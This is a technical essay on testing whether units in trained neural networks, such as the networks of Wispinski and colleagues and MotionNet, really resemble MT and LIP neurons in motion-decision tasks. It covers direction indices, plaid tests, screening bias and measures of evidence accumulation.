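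The excess of corrections is also only limited evidence that the network changed its mind. Suppose the decoded preference early in a trial is noise, correct half the time and unrelated to the final choice, which is correct 80% of the time. Then 40% of trials will look like corrections (0.5 × 0.8) and only 10% like new errors (0.5 × 0.2), although the network never had an early preference to change. Peixoto and colleagues argue that the patterns in their own data were not "foreordained", because their decoder had learned only from choices at the ends of trials. This shows that the decoder wasn't trained to find changes of mind, but it doesn't rule out that the early preferences were noise. Their test of stopping the dots is better evidence that those preferences were real.

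The monkey recordings beside the network's results come from the dorsal premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex, which plan and control movement, not from LIP. Peixoto and colleagues trained their two monkeys to report the direction by reaching for a target after a go signal, whereas the networks could respond at any time, using simulated saccades. Peixoto and colleagues caution that their DV includes every signal that predicts the choice, not only accumulated evidence. Similar curves therefore suggest that both systems contain a developing choice signal, but they don't connect the LSTM layer with LIP in particular.

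Across 2,712 decoded changes of mind in the monkey data, Peixoto and colleagues found that changes were more common early in a trial than late and came sooner when the motion was stronger. Wispinski and colleagues did not test for either pattern.

They did look for changes of mind in movement, training ten more networks to steer a simulated arm by controlling the forces at its shoulder and elbow. Thirteen people performed a similar task by reaching towards a screen. Both people and networks sometimes started towards one target and switched to the other, more often when the motion was weak. Corrections clearly outnumbered new errors in people, but only narrowly in the networks, where the one-tailed test gave p = 0.048 (a two-tailed test would have given about 0.096). The critic's estimate of reward at the end of a reach also varied with coherence much as people's confidence ratings did.

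### How the network was compared with the brain

Wispinski and colleagues compared the network with MT and LIP visually. They placed the example convolutional unit beside a published average of direction-selective MT neurons, and the example LSTM unit beside a published average of LIP neurons. Both averages came from a 2007 review by Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen. The example units came from one representative network with 64 convolutional and 128 LSTM units. The similarity is easy to see, but a reader cannot tell how many of the other units would resemble the same averages as closely.

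The researchers did not fit the units to recorded neurons or calculate a score for the match. The 75% and 72.9% are therefore shares of units that vary with coherence, and do not measure how closely any unit resembles a neuron. The researchers also did not use an untrained network as a baseline, or silence single units to test whether the selective ones affect the choice.

In the thesis, Wispinski raised and lowered the activity of single units in one network and reported shifts in its choices and response times similar to those caused by stimulating MT and LIP. Wispinski made such effects one of five conditions for primate-like decisions, because similar activity alone provides "only correlational evidence". The preprint leaves out both the experiment and the condition.

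The preprint's wording is also more cautious. It calls the two layers "rough analogues" of MT and LIP, while the thesis calls them "analogues". Wispinski and colleagues write in the preprint that the activity "suggests" a two-part mechanism, which extracts momentary motion from pixels and then accumulates it to a threshold. They describe their networks as highly abstract and say they were comparing algorithms, not biological detail such as the variability of spike counts. The units don't produce spikes, and the training rule is not biologically plausible. The networks also have no internal noise and no delays in sensing or moving, and the researchers say this is why the networks respond faster and less variably than animals.

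## Testing whether a unit responds like an MT neuron

MT neurons have other characteristic properties besides direction selectivity and the response to coherence. Their firing also depends on the speed of the motion, and it falls when dots moving in the opposite direction are added to the display. Many MT neurons also respond to the overall motion of a plaid, a pattern made of two overlapping gratings (sets of parallel stripes) that move in different directions. Researchers can test a unit for each of these properties, starting with the test that is easiest to pass. Each harder test rules out explanations that the easier ones leave open.

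Wispinski and colleagues used dots that moved at one speed and in two directions, so their results cover only direction and coherence. Rideaux and Welchman tested more properties with MotionNet, and still more with MotionNetxy, a later version they describe in *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*.

### The direction index

Some researchers use the index (P − N)/(P + N) instead of 1 − N/P, where P is the response to preferred motion and N the response to opposite motion. Matteucci, Bellacosa Marotti and colleagues (2023) did so in *Truly pattern*, a study of rat visual cortex. In the preprint, *Truly dorsal*, they counted a neuron as direction selective if this index exceeded 0.33, which means that it responded at least about twice as strongly to preferred motion as to opposite motion. A neuron exactly at that cut-off would score about 0.5 on 1 −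 N/P, so anyone who quotes a cut-off has to say which formula it belongs to.

Both indices also depend on what counts as zero activity. At 100% coherence, the invented convolutional unit's activity is 5.05 for rightward motion and 4.65 for leftward, which gives an index of 1 − 4.65/5.05, or 0.08. If the unit's activity is 4.5 when the screen is blank, subtracting this leaves 0.55 and 0.15, and the index rises to 0.73. Subtracting the activity at 0% coherence, 4.85, instead leaves 0.20 and −0.20, and the index rises to 2. The upper limit of about 0.1 for the example unit of Wispinski and colleagues likewise applies only to its raw activity.

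Matteucci and colleagues measured each neuron's responses relative to its spontaneous firing during a uniform grey screen. A unit's closest equivalent to this baseline is its activity during a blank video. The test should also cover at least eight directions, because a unit that prefers upward motion may score 0 if the researcher compares only left with right.

A unit that passes is not simply responding to brightness, flicker or the presence of dots. But V1 neurons can pass too. In the rats, 78 of the 258 V1 neurons that responded to the stimuli passed.

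### The response to coherence

The example unit of Wispinski and colleagues, like many MT neurons, is roughly linear in coherence. But a unit that adds up activity over the whole image will be nearly linear whatever it detects, as long as the dots are far enough apart to contribute separately. Suppose its average activity is S when all the dots move coherently and R when they all move at random. At coherence c, its average activity is then

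c · S + (1 − c) · R

which is a straight line with slope S − R. The MT units in MotionNetxy behaved in this way. Averaging their responses to 0% and 100% coherence predicted their responses to 50% almost perfectly (r = 0.99).

The formula also shows that a unit's activity can fall as coherence in the opposite direction rises, even if opposite motion doesn't suppress the unit. Random dots include some chance motion in the preferred direction, which disappears as coherence rises.

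In MT, the lines for the two directions slope opposite ways. Checking a unit for this pattern is more informative than checking how straight its lines are. Wispinski and colleagues ran a separate regression for each direction, but a unit with no direction selectivity can pass both.

A five-pixel-wide kernel like those in the paper can produce such a unit. Suppose one row of the kernel has weights of 1 on pixels 1 and 5 of the oldest frame and on pixels 2 and 4 of the newest, with an offset of −1. A dot that jumps right, from pixel 1 to pixel 4, gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A dot that jumps left, from pixel 5 to pixel 2, also gives 1. A dot that lands on only one of the weighted pixels gives 0. Summed over the image, these outputs give the number of coherent jumps in either direction. The unit's activity rises equally steeply with coherence in both directions, so both regressions are significant,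 yet its direction index is 0.

A single regression that covers both directions avoids the problem. Let s be the signed coherence, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward:

activity = b₀ + b₁ · s + b₂ · |s|

Here b₁ is half the difference between the rightward and leftward slopes, and b₂ is half their sum. Only b₁ is evidence of direction selectivity. The table shows how this works for four invented units, assuming that every nonzero slope is significant.

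| Invented unit | Rightward slope | Leftward slope | Separate regressions | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite slopes, as in MT | +3 | −2 | Both directions | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal slopes | +3 | +3 | Both directions | 0 | 3 |
| Unequal slopes, same sign | +3 | +1 | Both directions | 1 | 2 |
| One flat slope | +3 | 0 | Rightward only | 1.5 | 1.5 |

This ambiguity affects the 63.3% of convolutional units that Wispinski and colleagues found significant for both directions. The example unit in the main text has opposite slopes, like the first unit in the table, but the supplement also shows a unit that is selective for both directions "in the same way". The preprint doesn't report how many units are of each kind, so the 63.3% could consist mostly of MT-like units or contain hardly any.

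The 11.7% of units with only one significant slope need the same check. A p-value of 0.04 for one direction and 0.06 for the other doesn't show that the two slopes differ. Wispinski and colleagues plan to release their data and code when the paper is published, so anyone could then calculate b₁ for every unit.

### Speed tuning

A grating has a spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of visual angle, and a temporal frequency, the number of stripes that pass a point each second. Its speed is

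speed = temporal frequency / spatial frequency

A grating with 1 stripe per degree and 4 stripes passing per second moves at 4 degrees per second. So does one with 2 stripes per degree and 8 passing per second.

A neuron with separable tuning prefers the same temporal frequency whatever the spatial frequency. If it prefers 4 stripes per second, it responds best to a grating with 1 stripe per degree at 4 degrees per second, and to a grating with 2 stripes per degree at 2 degrees per second. A speed-tuned neuron prefers 4 degrees per second for both gratings, so its preferred temporal frequency doubles when the spatial frequency doubles. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of neuron by measuring activity at different speeds with only one stripe width.

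To distinguish speed tuning from separable tuning in MotionNetxy, Rideaux and Welchman showed the network gratings with every combination of six spatial and six temporal frequencies. They then compared each unit's 36 responses with the patterns expected from each kind of tuning. The V1 units had separable tuning, while the MT layer contained units of both kinds, as macaque MT does. Speed tuning is therefore evidence that a unit is not V1-like, but a unit without it may still resemble many MT neurons.

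Among 568 MT units from ten trained copies of MotionNetxy, those with stronger speed tuning also tended to follow the motion of the whole plaid (r = 0.72). Earlier macaque recordings had shown no such relationship. Rideaux and Welchman suggest that the recorded neurons covered too narrow a range of speed tuning to reveal it.

The original MotionNet's most convincing prediction also involved speed. Rideaux and Welchman made its training videos by sliding patches of 200 photographs. After training, the network correctly classified about 80% of new videos into 64 combinations of direction and speed, where chance was 1.56%. Each MT unit's preferred direction and speed were training targets, but the sharpness of its direction tuning was not.

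Units tuned to fast motion developed sharper direction tuning than units tuned to slow motion. Rideaux and Welchman traced this to the photographs. When a picture moves slowly, a few frames look much the same whichever way it goes, so a unit tuned to slow motion also responds to neighbouring directions. When the picture moves fast, the frames for different directions soon differ.

They then reanalysed published recordings from 48 macaque MT neurons and found the same trend. Neurons that preferred faster motion had narrower direction tuning, with a correlation of −0.45 (p = 0.001). The correlation is moderate, accounting for about 20% of the variation, and the researchers excluded outliers before calculating it. The shared trend is still stronger evidence that the units resemble MT neurons than their preferred directions and speeds are, because nobody had trained the network to produce it.

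Storrs and Maiello draw the same distinction in their 2020 commentary, *A Model for Neural Network Modeling in Neuroscience*. They write that the similarity in tuning between MotionNet's MT units and neurons is "largely dictated by the training objective", but that the link between speed and tuning width is not. They also expect MotionNet to fit behavioural or brain data poorly in numerical terms. It underestimates the speed of low-contrast patterns, as people do, but at contrasts about ten times lower. A comparison should therefore report the stimulus values at which an effect occurs as well as the shape of the curve.

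### Suppression by opposite motion

To test for suppression, a researcher measures a unit's response to preferred motion alone (P), then its response to the same motion with opposite motion added (M). A simple index is

suppression = 1 − M/P

Adding dots that move in another direction suppresses MT neurons but has little effect on V1 neurons. Suppression is the fraction by which activity falls, so a drop from 40 to 24 is a suppression of 0.4.

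To test whether motion in other directions suppresses a unit, the number of dots moving in its preferred direction has to stay the same. Rideaux and Welchman tested MotionNet with 12 dots. About two-thirds always moved in a unit's preferred direction, and the rest moved in that direction or in one of the seven others. If all 12 dots moved in the preferred direction and four then reversed, a unit whose activity was proportional to the number of dots moving in that direction would lose a third of its activity without any suppression. To show suppression, the unit would have to respond less to all 12 dots than to the remaining eight alone.

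MotionNet's V1 units changed only slightly in this test, while its MT units showed suppression like that in macaque MT. The faster an MT unit's preferred speed, the closer its most suppressive direction was to its preferred direction (correlation −0.87). This relationship was much weaker among the V1 units (−0.21).

Some of the suppression may come from the softmax applied to MotionNet's output, which rescales the activities of all 64 units so that they add up to 1. When opposite motion increases the activity of one unit, the others must fall, even if nothing inhibits them. Measuring activity before the softmax would remove this effect.

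The MT layer of MotionNetxy has no softmax. Rideaux and Welchman report that its units, like MT neurons, are suppressed by motion at speeds they don't prefer. However, they illustrate this with selected units beside recordings from two neurons, which shows that such units exist but not how common they are.

If a unit passes a properly controlled test, dots elsewhere in the image reduce its response, so it does more than detect local motion. Comparing it with V1 units in the same network helps show where this effect arises.

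### The plaid test

Through a small opening, you can see only the part of an edge's motion that is at right angles to the edge. This is the aperture problem, and it affects any neuron whose receptive field covers only a small part of the image. When two gratings overlap, one moving up and to the right and the other down and to the right, people usually see a single plaid moving right. A component-selective neuron responds to the gratings separately, so it fires most when one of them moves in the neuron's preferred direction, while a pattern-selective neuron fires most when the plaid as a whole moves in that direction.

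To classify a unit, a researcher measures its responses to single gratings and to plaids in evenly spaced directions. The grating responses then provide two predictions for the plaid responses:

- If the unit is pattern selective, its plaid curve should be the same as its grating curve.
- If it is component selective, its plaid curve should be the average of two copies of the grating curve, shifted in opposite directions by half the angle between the gratings.

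MotionNetxy's plaids combined two gratings that moved in directions 135 degrees apart. The plaids themselves moved in 16 directions, spaced 22.5 degrees apart. If a unit prefers gratings that move at 0 degrees, the pattern prediction has one peak, at 0 degrees. The component prediction adds two copies of the unit's grating tuning curve, shifted three steps in opposite directions, so it has peaks 67.5 degrees to either side of 0.

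Let r_p be the correlation between the measured plaid responses and the pattern prediction, r_c their correlation with the component prediction, and r_pc the correlation between the two predictions. Because the predictions may resemble each other, the test uses partial correlations, which remove the part that they share:

R_p = (r_p − r_c · r_pc) / √((1 − r_c²)(1 − r_pc²))

R_c = (r_c − r_p · r_pc) / √((1 − r_p²)(1 − r_pc²))

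Suppose that r_p = 0.8, r_c = 0.3 and r_pc = 0.2. Then

R_p = (0.8 − 0.06) / √(0.91 × 0.96) = 0.74 / 0.935 = 0.79

R_c = (0.3 − 0.16) / √(0.36 × 0.96) = 0.14 / 0.588 = 0.24

The next step converts each partial correlation R into a z score, where n is the number of directions:

Z = (√(n − 3) / 2) · ln((1 + R) / (1 − R))

With 16 directions, Z_p is 3.88 and Z_c is 0.88. By the usual rule, a unit is pattern selective if Z_p exceeds both 0 and Z_c by more than 1.28, which corresponds to 90% confidence. It is component selective if Z_c exceeds both 0 and Z_p by the same margin, and otherwise it is unclassified. Here Z_p is 3.00 above Z_c, so the unit is pattern selective. The preprint by Matteucci and colleagues prints Z_c where it should have Z_p in one line of this rule.

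A unit's classification depends on how many directions the researcher tests. With 16 directions, a unit with R_p = 0.4 and R_c = 0.2 has z scores of 1.53 and 0.73, which leave it unclassified. With 64 directions and the same correlations, the scores are 3.31 and 1.58, and the unit is classified as pattern selective. The extra directions add little information because a unit responds similarly to neighbouring directions. A fair comparison uses the same number of directions as the neural recordings, even though it is easy to test a network with hundreds.

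In MotionNet, the V1 units were component selective and the MT units were all pattern selective. Macaque MT contains both kinds of neuron and some unclassified ones. MotionNet had not been trained on plaids, so its MT units generalised to a new stimulus. But their training target was the velocity of a whole picture, and responding to the motion of a whole plaid is a natural extension of that.

MotionNetxy had a less specific training target. The network was trained to output horizontal and vertical velocity as two numbers, and nobody assigned a direction or speed to the 64 units in its MT layer. These units developed a mixture of component and pattern selectivity, which is closer to macaque MT. The component-selective units were more sharply tuned for gratings, and the pattern-selective units for plaids. Rideaux and Welchman suggest that having both types helps the network estimate velocity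 in simple and complex images.

A unit can pass the plaid test without being more like MT than V1. *Model-based analysis of pattern motion processing in mouse primary visual cortex* describes component-selective and pattern-selective neurons in mouse V1, as well as unclassified ones that may be intermediate. Matteucci and colleagues found that 6% of direction-selective neurons in rat V1 were pattern selective, as were 9% in LM, a neighbouring visual area. They also cite a study that found pattern-selective neurons (9%) in the V1 of awake macaques, although such neurons are almost absent under anaesthesia. The test is more informative when the network's earlier layer fails it and the proposed MT layer passes.

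### Whether a simple filter can pass

A unit might pass the plaid test without combining separate motion signals. Matteucci and colleagues showed this with simulated linear filters, which add up weighted brightness values and had alternating light and dark bands. Filters with long, narrow bands had two peaks in their plaid tuning, 60 degrees to either side of the preferred grating direction, as expected for component selectivity when the plaid's gratings are 120 degrees apart. As the bands became shorter and wider, the tuning broadened until the two peaks merged into one. This broader tuning alone made the filter look pattern selective.

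This matters particularly for rodents, whose visual neurons tend to have short, wide receptive fields. Matteucci and colleagues tested whether such receptive fields could explain the pattern-selective neurons they found in rats. They showed the rats movies of random noise and averaged the frames that came before each neuron's spikes to estimate its linear receptive field. They then passed the gratings and plaids through this estimated filter, set negative results to zero, and classified the predicted responses in the usual way.

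They applied this to 17 pattern-selective and 58 component-selective neurons, this time without requiring direction selectivity. Most of the component-selective neurons kept their classification, but none of the 17 pattern-selective ones did. The median Z_p of those 17 fell from about 2 to 0, while their median Z_c rose from near 0 to about 2. They concluded that these neurons combine motion signals nonlinearly, and found the same tendency in the units of DorsalNet, a network model of motion processing in monkeys.

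The estimated receptive fields of pattern-selective neurons were fainter than those of component-selective ones. Nonlinear processing would produce this difference, but a noisy estimate could also lose a neuron's true tuning. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many of the 17 neurons became component selective rather than unclassified.

The same check is easier with an artificial unit, because the researcher can read a filter in the first convolutional layer directly from the weights and can estimate a deeper unit's filter from as many noise movies as they like. If the linear filter alone passes the plaid test, a broad receptive field is enough to explain the result. Small kernels leave little room for long, narrow bands, so the 5-by-5-pixel kernels of Wispinski and colleagues would need this check. The result could still be in their favor, since MotionNet's V1 units were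 component selective with kernels only slightly larger, at 6 by 6 pixels.

### Similar responses from different wiring

MotionNet also shows that units can reproduce MT responses without the wiring researchers expected. In 2006, Rust and colleagues proposed a model in which each V1 neuron most strongly excites the MT neurons that share its preferred direction. Rideaux and Welchman compared this model with the weights MotionNet had learned.

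The V1 units were aligned by preferred direction, and their connections to the MT units were averaged. The average weights were mainly inhibitory and peaked 90 degrees to either side of the preferred direction, not at it. A V1 unit's preferred direction predicted which MT units it inhibited most better than which it excited most, so the network worked mainly by ruling out the wrong directions.

The pattern was similar in MotionNetxy, but inhibition and excitation were more evenly balanced. The amount of inhibition therefore depends partly on whether the network classifies its input into 64 categories or outputs two numbers. Both networks produced pattern-selective units, so we cannot infer a unit's wiring from the fact that it passes the plaid test.

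It is also unknown which wiring is closer to the macaque's. Rideaux and Welchman note that nobody can yet measure enough connections between neurons in different cortical areas, and the preferences of those neurons, to find out. Storrs and Maiello regard the dominance of inhibition as a prediction that physiologists could test.

### Networks that fail on random dots

All these tests assume, perhaps wrongly, that a network responds to artificial patterns much as it does to its training videos. In *Object segmentation from common fate*, Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge tested 40 optical-flow networks, which estimate how each part of an image moves from one frame to the next. They compared these with a 1998 model by Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger, fitted to recordings from MT. This motion-energy model applies filters for particular directions and speeds directly to the pixels, and a further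 stage combines the filter outputs to resolve the aperture problem.

Tangemann and colleagues tested motion models on outlining a moving object, not on judging its direction. They kept each motion model fixed and trained the same kind of segmentation network on its output, using 901 realistic videos. They then tested each network on new videos and on random-dot versions of those videos, in which the dots moved like the original scene but no single frame revealed the object. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area covered by either, so 1 is perfect.

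| Motion model | Original videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-energy model | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow, the best flow network on dots | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowFormer++, the best flow network on original videos | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Motion-energy design, trained from random weights | 0.593 | 0.027 |

The networks that did best on ordinary video did especially badly on dots. In a related test, 12 people watched a shape made of moving dots and then picked it out from two alternatives. The motion-energy model matched their performance, but none of the flow networks did.

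The last row of the table is the most relevant to MT analogues. Tangemann and colleagues kept the design of the motion-energy model but replaced its weights with random ones and trained them together with the segmentation network. The resulting model was almost useless on dots, so an MT-like design doesn't guarantee MT-like behaviour after training.

Training on ordinary images doesn't always lead to this failure. Rideaux and Welchman trained MotionNetxy only on moving photographs, yet it could determine the direction of random dots, and its accuracy declined gradually as coherence fell, as a monkey's does. Researchers therefore have to test each network with the same kind of dots used to test the neurons. Wispinski and colleagues trained their networks on dots from the start, so it is still an open question whether the same units would also respond like MT neurons to gratings, plaids or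 natural video.

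## Testing whether a unit responds like an LIP neuron

Researchers compare their units with LIP curves averaged across neurons. Experimenters selected those neurons with a separate task, then arranged the display to suit each one. Units in a trained network have usually gone through neither step, so a fair comparison starts with how the neurons were selected and tested.

### How a neuron gets into the average

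In the screening task, which has no moving dots, the monkey looks at a central spot while a target appears elsewhere on the screen. It must wait for the spot to disappear before moving its eyes to the target. Shadlen and Newsome varied the wait from 0.5 to 2 seconds and searched for neurons that fired during it. This firing might only be a response to the visible target, so they also tested nearly every neuron with a version in which the target vanished after 200 milliseconds and the monkey had to remember its location. A neuron that keeps firing through the wait in this version has persistent activity.

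The experimenters found each neuron's response field by moving the target around the screen, and then arranged the choice targets and the direction of motion to suit it. "Motion towards the field" is therefore a different direction for different neurons, and the average makes sense only because they aligned the neurons this way.

The screen assumes that a neuron that keeps firing after its stimulus has gone can hold a signal over time, as adding up evidence requires. Meister, Hennig and Huk tested this assumption on a broader sample in *Signal Multiplexing and Single-Neuron Computations in Lateral Intraparietal Area During Decision-Making* (2013). They recorded from 80 neurons that preferred one target location at some stage of the eye-movement tasks, whether or not the neurons had persistent activity. They classed a neuron as persistent if its firing differed between saccades into its response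 field and saccades away from it in at least 40% of the time bins during the memory delay. Of the 80 neurons, 47 met this criterion.

They then compared how well each neuron separated the two saccades during the memory delay with how well it separated the two choices during the motion. The two were weakly related, with persistent activity accounting for only about 12% of the variation in choice signals (r² = 0.12). One neuron with little persistent activity signalled the choice strongly. Shadlen and Newsome had earlier found the opposite in 4 of their 104 screened neurons, which did not signal the choice until the dots had disappeared. Persistent activity alone is therefore a poor reason to include or exclude a neuron or a unit.

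### What goes into the ramp

The average of all 80 neurons also ramped, so the screen for persistent activity cannot create the ramp. Averaging over different neurons contributes much more. Meister and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the neurons into six groups of 9 to 15, based on how their firing changed during the first 700 milliseconds of motion. In two groups, firing mostly fell, and the responses for the two choices separated only late or moderately. In another, the responses separated, but the gap between them did not grow gradually. When the researchers averaged one example neuron from each group, the result was close to the textbook ramp.

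The program uses k-means, a method that returns as many groups as the user requests. The researchers chose six after comparing several results by eye, so the number has no special significance. The variety among the neurons doesn't depend on that choice.

Three invented neurons show how an average can ramp when none of its members does:

| Neuron | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
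| B | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Each neuron's firing rate jumps once and then stays constant, but the average across neurons rises gradually. Averaging over trials can also make a single neuron's jumps look like a gradual rise, which only single-trial analyses can reveal. A published LIP average is therefore a bad template for a single unit. A unit that jumps may closely resemble several real neurons, while one that ramps smoothly may resemble the average but few of the neurons in it. Researchers should compare single units with single neurons, and averages of units with averages of neurons.

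The target in the response field also affects the curves. In the usual task, this small red spot stays on the screen throughout the motion. Meister and colleagues mixed these trials with others in which both targets flashed for 100 milliseconds and disappeared before the dots came on. The monkeys did about equally well in both conditions (79.5% and 78.2% correct for one monkey, 78.2% and 78.7% for the other). Yet the 47 neurons with persistent activity fired about 25% less on average during the motion when the targets had only flashed, though some fired more. A sizeable part of the usual LIP response is therefore a response to the visible target and not to the motion evidence.

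The researchers hadn't expected this, because the same neurons had fired about equally in the screening tasks whether the target stayed on or vanished. A neuron that responds a certain way in a screening task may not respond that way in the motion task.

The ramps themselves also looked wrong at first. Stronger motion produced steeper slopes, as expected, but they started from a lower level. Meister and colleagues separated the two effects by calculating, for each coherence,

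D = R_in − R_out

N = (R_in + R_out) / 2

where R_in is the average firing rate before choices into the response field and R_out the rate before choices away from it. D is the part that depends on direction, and N is the part that doesn't. Suppose a neuron fires at 31 and 25 spikes per second for the two choices when motion is weak, and at 34 and 14 when it is strong. The rate for choices into the field barely changes, from 31 to 34. But D rises from 6 to 20, while N falls from 28 to 24.

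In the recordings, D grew with coherence, as in earlier studies. N fell with coherence. This effect was about as large as the change in D and appeared earlier. The researchers suspected that strong motion in one part of the visual field dampens responses to objects elsewhere. They thought the drop in N showed up because only 200 milliseconds separated the targets from the motion, compared with at least 500 in other experiments. When they recorded 10 more neurons on trials without targets, the drop largely disappeared and the ramps looked more conventional.

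That last condition is the best match for many networks, although its data come from few neurons. Wispinski and colleagues gave their networks video of dots without targets, but the LIP average they plotted comes from the standard task. If a unit's overall activity differs from LIP's, a researcher should check whether a visible target could explain the difference. Calculating D for each unit removes any part of the activity that is the same for both choices.

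### Motion or target in the response field

Whether an LIP neuron appears to accumulate evidence depends on what the experimenter puts in its response field. Shushruth, Mazurek and Shadlen (2018), in *Comparison of Decision-Related Signals in Sensory and Motor Preparatory Responses of Neurons in Area LIP*, recorded the same neurons with either the moving dots or a choice target in the response field. The neurons responded during the task in both cases, but their activity reflected the accumulation of evidence only when the target was in the field.

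Recordings from hundreds of LIP neurons at once fit this result. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* describes a weighted sum of the population's activity that follows the accumulating evidence. This signal depends on a small subset of neurons whose response fields overlap the choice targets. Another subset, which is direction selective and has response fields over the dots, appears to carry the momentary evidence. So LIP may contain neurons that would usually be described as MT-like. Ibos and Freedman (2017), in *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex*, likewise found selectivity for colour and direction of motion in LIP, in monkeys looking for a particular combination of the two. A unit that follows the current motion therefore resembles some LIP neurons, though not the ones that make up the familiar average response.

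So and Shadlen (2022), in *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, show that an LIP neuron's activity during a decision depends on where its response field lies relative to the choice targets. Their monkeys judged the motion, looked at a neutral target, returned their gaze to the centre, and only then reported the direction. During the motion, 90 neurons had a choice target in their response field, and their firing built up or fell according to the strength of the motion. Another 177 neurons showed no significant effect of motion strength during this period. When the monkey shifted its gaze, the first group stopped signalling the choice and the second group began to signal it, because their response fields now covered the targets' locations.

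The two groups differed only in the location of their response fields. A researcher who had recorded just during the motion period might have concluded that two-thirds of these neurons were not involved in the decision.

A unit that receives sums over the whole image, as in the network of Wispinski and colleagues, has no response field in this sense, so an experimenter cannot move the target into or out of it, or shift the network's gaze. At best, such a unit can match LIP neurons in one arrangement of the task, and even that arrangement may be a special case. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) points out that the simple picture of LIP comes from decisions that the monkey reports with a single action, which is also the only kind of report these networks make.

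### A screen for a network without eyes

If the neurons were selected with a screening test, the units should be selected with a comparable one. Wispinski and colleagues instead compared an unscreened LSTM unit with an average of screened neurons. A substitute for the delayed-saccade task should identify units that maintain a signal without a supporting stimulus on the screen, and determine which response each unit prefers. It should not use moving dots, so that the motion trials remain a separate test.

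The closest substitute is a cued delay. The researcher adds an input that briefly signals "left" or "right", leaves the screen blank for a random interval, and rewards the network for making the cued response only after a go signal. A unit passes if its activity during the blank interval depends on the cue. The 40% rule of Meister and colleagues would work here with time steps in place of bins.

The drawback is that the network must also learn the cued task, and training it to remember a cue could create units with persistent activity that would not have arisen from the motion task alone. One safeguard is to train a second set of networks on motion only and check whether their units behave the same way on motion trials.

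An easier alternative uses an existing network. The researcher shows the network strong motion, then blank frames, while holding its action at "wait". Units pass if their activity at the end of the blank period still differs between leftward and rightward motion. But this test cannot separate a memory of the motion from a plan to respond, and it uses the same kind of stimulus as the main experiment. It is better described as a test of memory than as a replacement for the monkeys' screening task.

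Whichever screen they use, researchers should determine each unit's preferred response from the screening trials. Suppose a unit has no choice signal, and the measured difference between its activity on "left" and "right" trials is pure noise with a standard error of 1. If the researcher labels whichever response had more activity in those same trials "preferred", the difference is always positive and averages 0.8. Averaging many such units will then show a clear separation between choices, even though none of the units has a choice signal. In the monkey experiments, researchers determined each neuron's preferred response from the location of its response field before the motion task began.

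The results should cover the excluded units too. For example, if 40 of 128 units pass the screen, activity might build up during motion in 30 of those 40 and in 20 of the other 88. That is 75% of the units that passed but only 39% of all units in the layer. Only the 75% figure is comparable with recordings from screened neurons, but it overstates how common the build-up is in the layer as a whole.

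### Build-up slope against coherence

The build-up slope of an LIP-like unit should depend on the strength and direction of the motion. In LIP neurons, So and Shadlen measured the change in firing over the first 200 milliseconds in which the neurons appeared to be integrating evidence, and plotted it against signed motion strength. The two were clearly related in the 90 neurons with a target in their field (p = 0.0001).

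At 60 frames per second, 200 milliseconds contains 12 video frames. Wispinski and colleagues calculated the build-up slope over only the first sample of motion, and one sample is too few to identify an accumulator.

Suppose every sample is worth 10. One unit adds up the samples, another simply follows the current sample, and a third adds each new sample but loses half its previous value at every step:

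| Unit | After 1 sample | After 2 samples | After 3 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulates | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Follows the current sample | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loses half at each step | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |

After one sample, all three read 10. If the motion is half as strong, each sample is worth 5 and all three read 5. A regression on the first step gives them the same slope, so all three would count as showing "accumulation dynamics". The 72.9% of LSTM units that passed could therefore include units that only copy the output of the convolutional layer.

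In the 180 Hz networks, which Wispinski and colleagues used for this test, each frame's sample enters the LSTM layer on three successive passes. Reading the three units after the third pass would give 30, 10 and 17.5, but this wouldn't solve the problem, and the test has to extend over several frames. The scale of a unit's activity is arbitrary, and with motion half as strong the readings would be 15, 5 and 8.75, so each unit's activity is still proportional to the strength of the motion. A rise across the three passes wouldn't show that a unit accumulates evidence either, because the network has only received the same sample three times.

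A simple version compares the effect of coherence at two times. Fit activity against signed coherence after one sample and again after n samples, then divide the second slope by the first. This cancels the unit's arbitrary scale. For a unit that keeps a fraction u of its value from one sample to the next, the expected ratio is

G(n) = 1 + u + u² + … + u^(n−1)

which gives these values:

| Unit | u | G(3) | G(12) |
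|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulates | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Loses a tenth at each step | 0.9 | 2.71 | 7.18 |
| Loses half at each step | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Follows the current sample | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Three samples are enough to distinguish an accumulator from a unit that follows the current sample, but they barely distinguish an accumulator from a unit that loses a tenth of its value at each step. That second distinction requires a window closer to the 12 frames that So and Shadlen's measure would cover. The ratio is unstable when the first slope is small, so estimating it takes many trials. A unit whose first slope is indistinguishable from zero needs a different measure.

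With longer windows, many trials end before the window does. Excluding those trials removes the ones with the strongest evidence, and it removes more of them at high coherence, which flattens the slope. A researcher studying a network can avoid this by holding its action at "wait" so that the dots keep moving for the whole window. The network receives its previous action as an input, but "wait" is the same input it would receive in any trial before a response.

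The test also has to compare the slopes for the two directions. As with the convolutional units, a unit whose activity rises equally for leftward and rightward motion can pass two separate regressions. Meister and colleagues found a large nondirectional effect in real LIP neurons, so such an effect doesn't disqualify a unit. But a unit that shows only this effect has no preferred choice, and the preprint's supplement shows an LSTM unit of this kind.

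### What the longer traces add

Wispinski and colleagues also plotted LSTM activity over whole trials, and these plots are better evidence than the one-step slopes. Their example unit keeps moving away from its starting level as the trial goes on, whereas a unit that only followed the current sample would level off immediately.

As a control, the researchers trained networks in which an ordinary layer with no memory replaced the LSTM layer. In their example unit from such a network, information about the decision appears only on the last time step before the response, whereas in the LSTM example it appears gradually. This difference would be expected if the network without memory responds to a single extreme sample and the LSTM network builds up to its decision.

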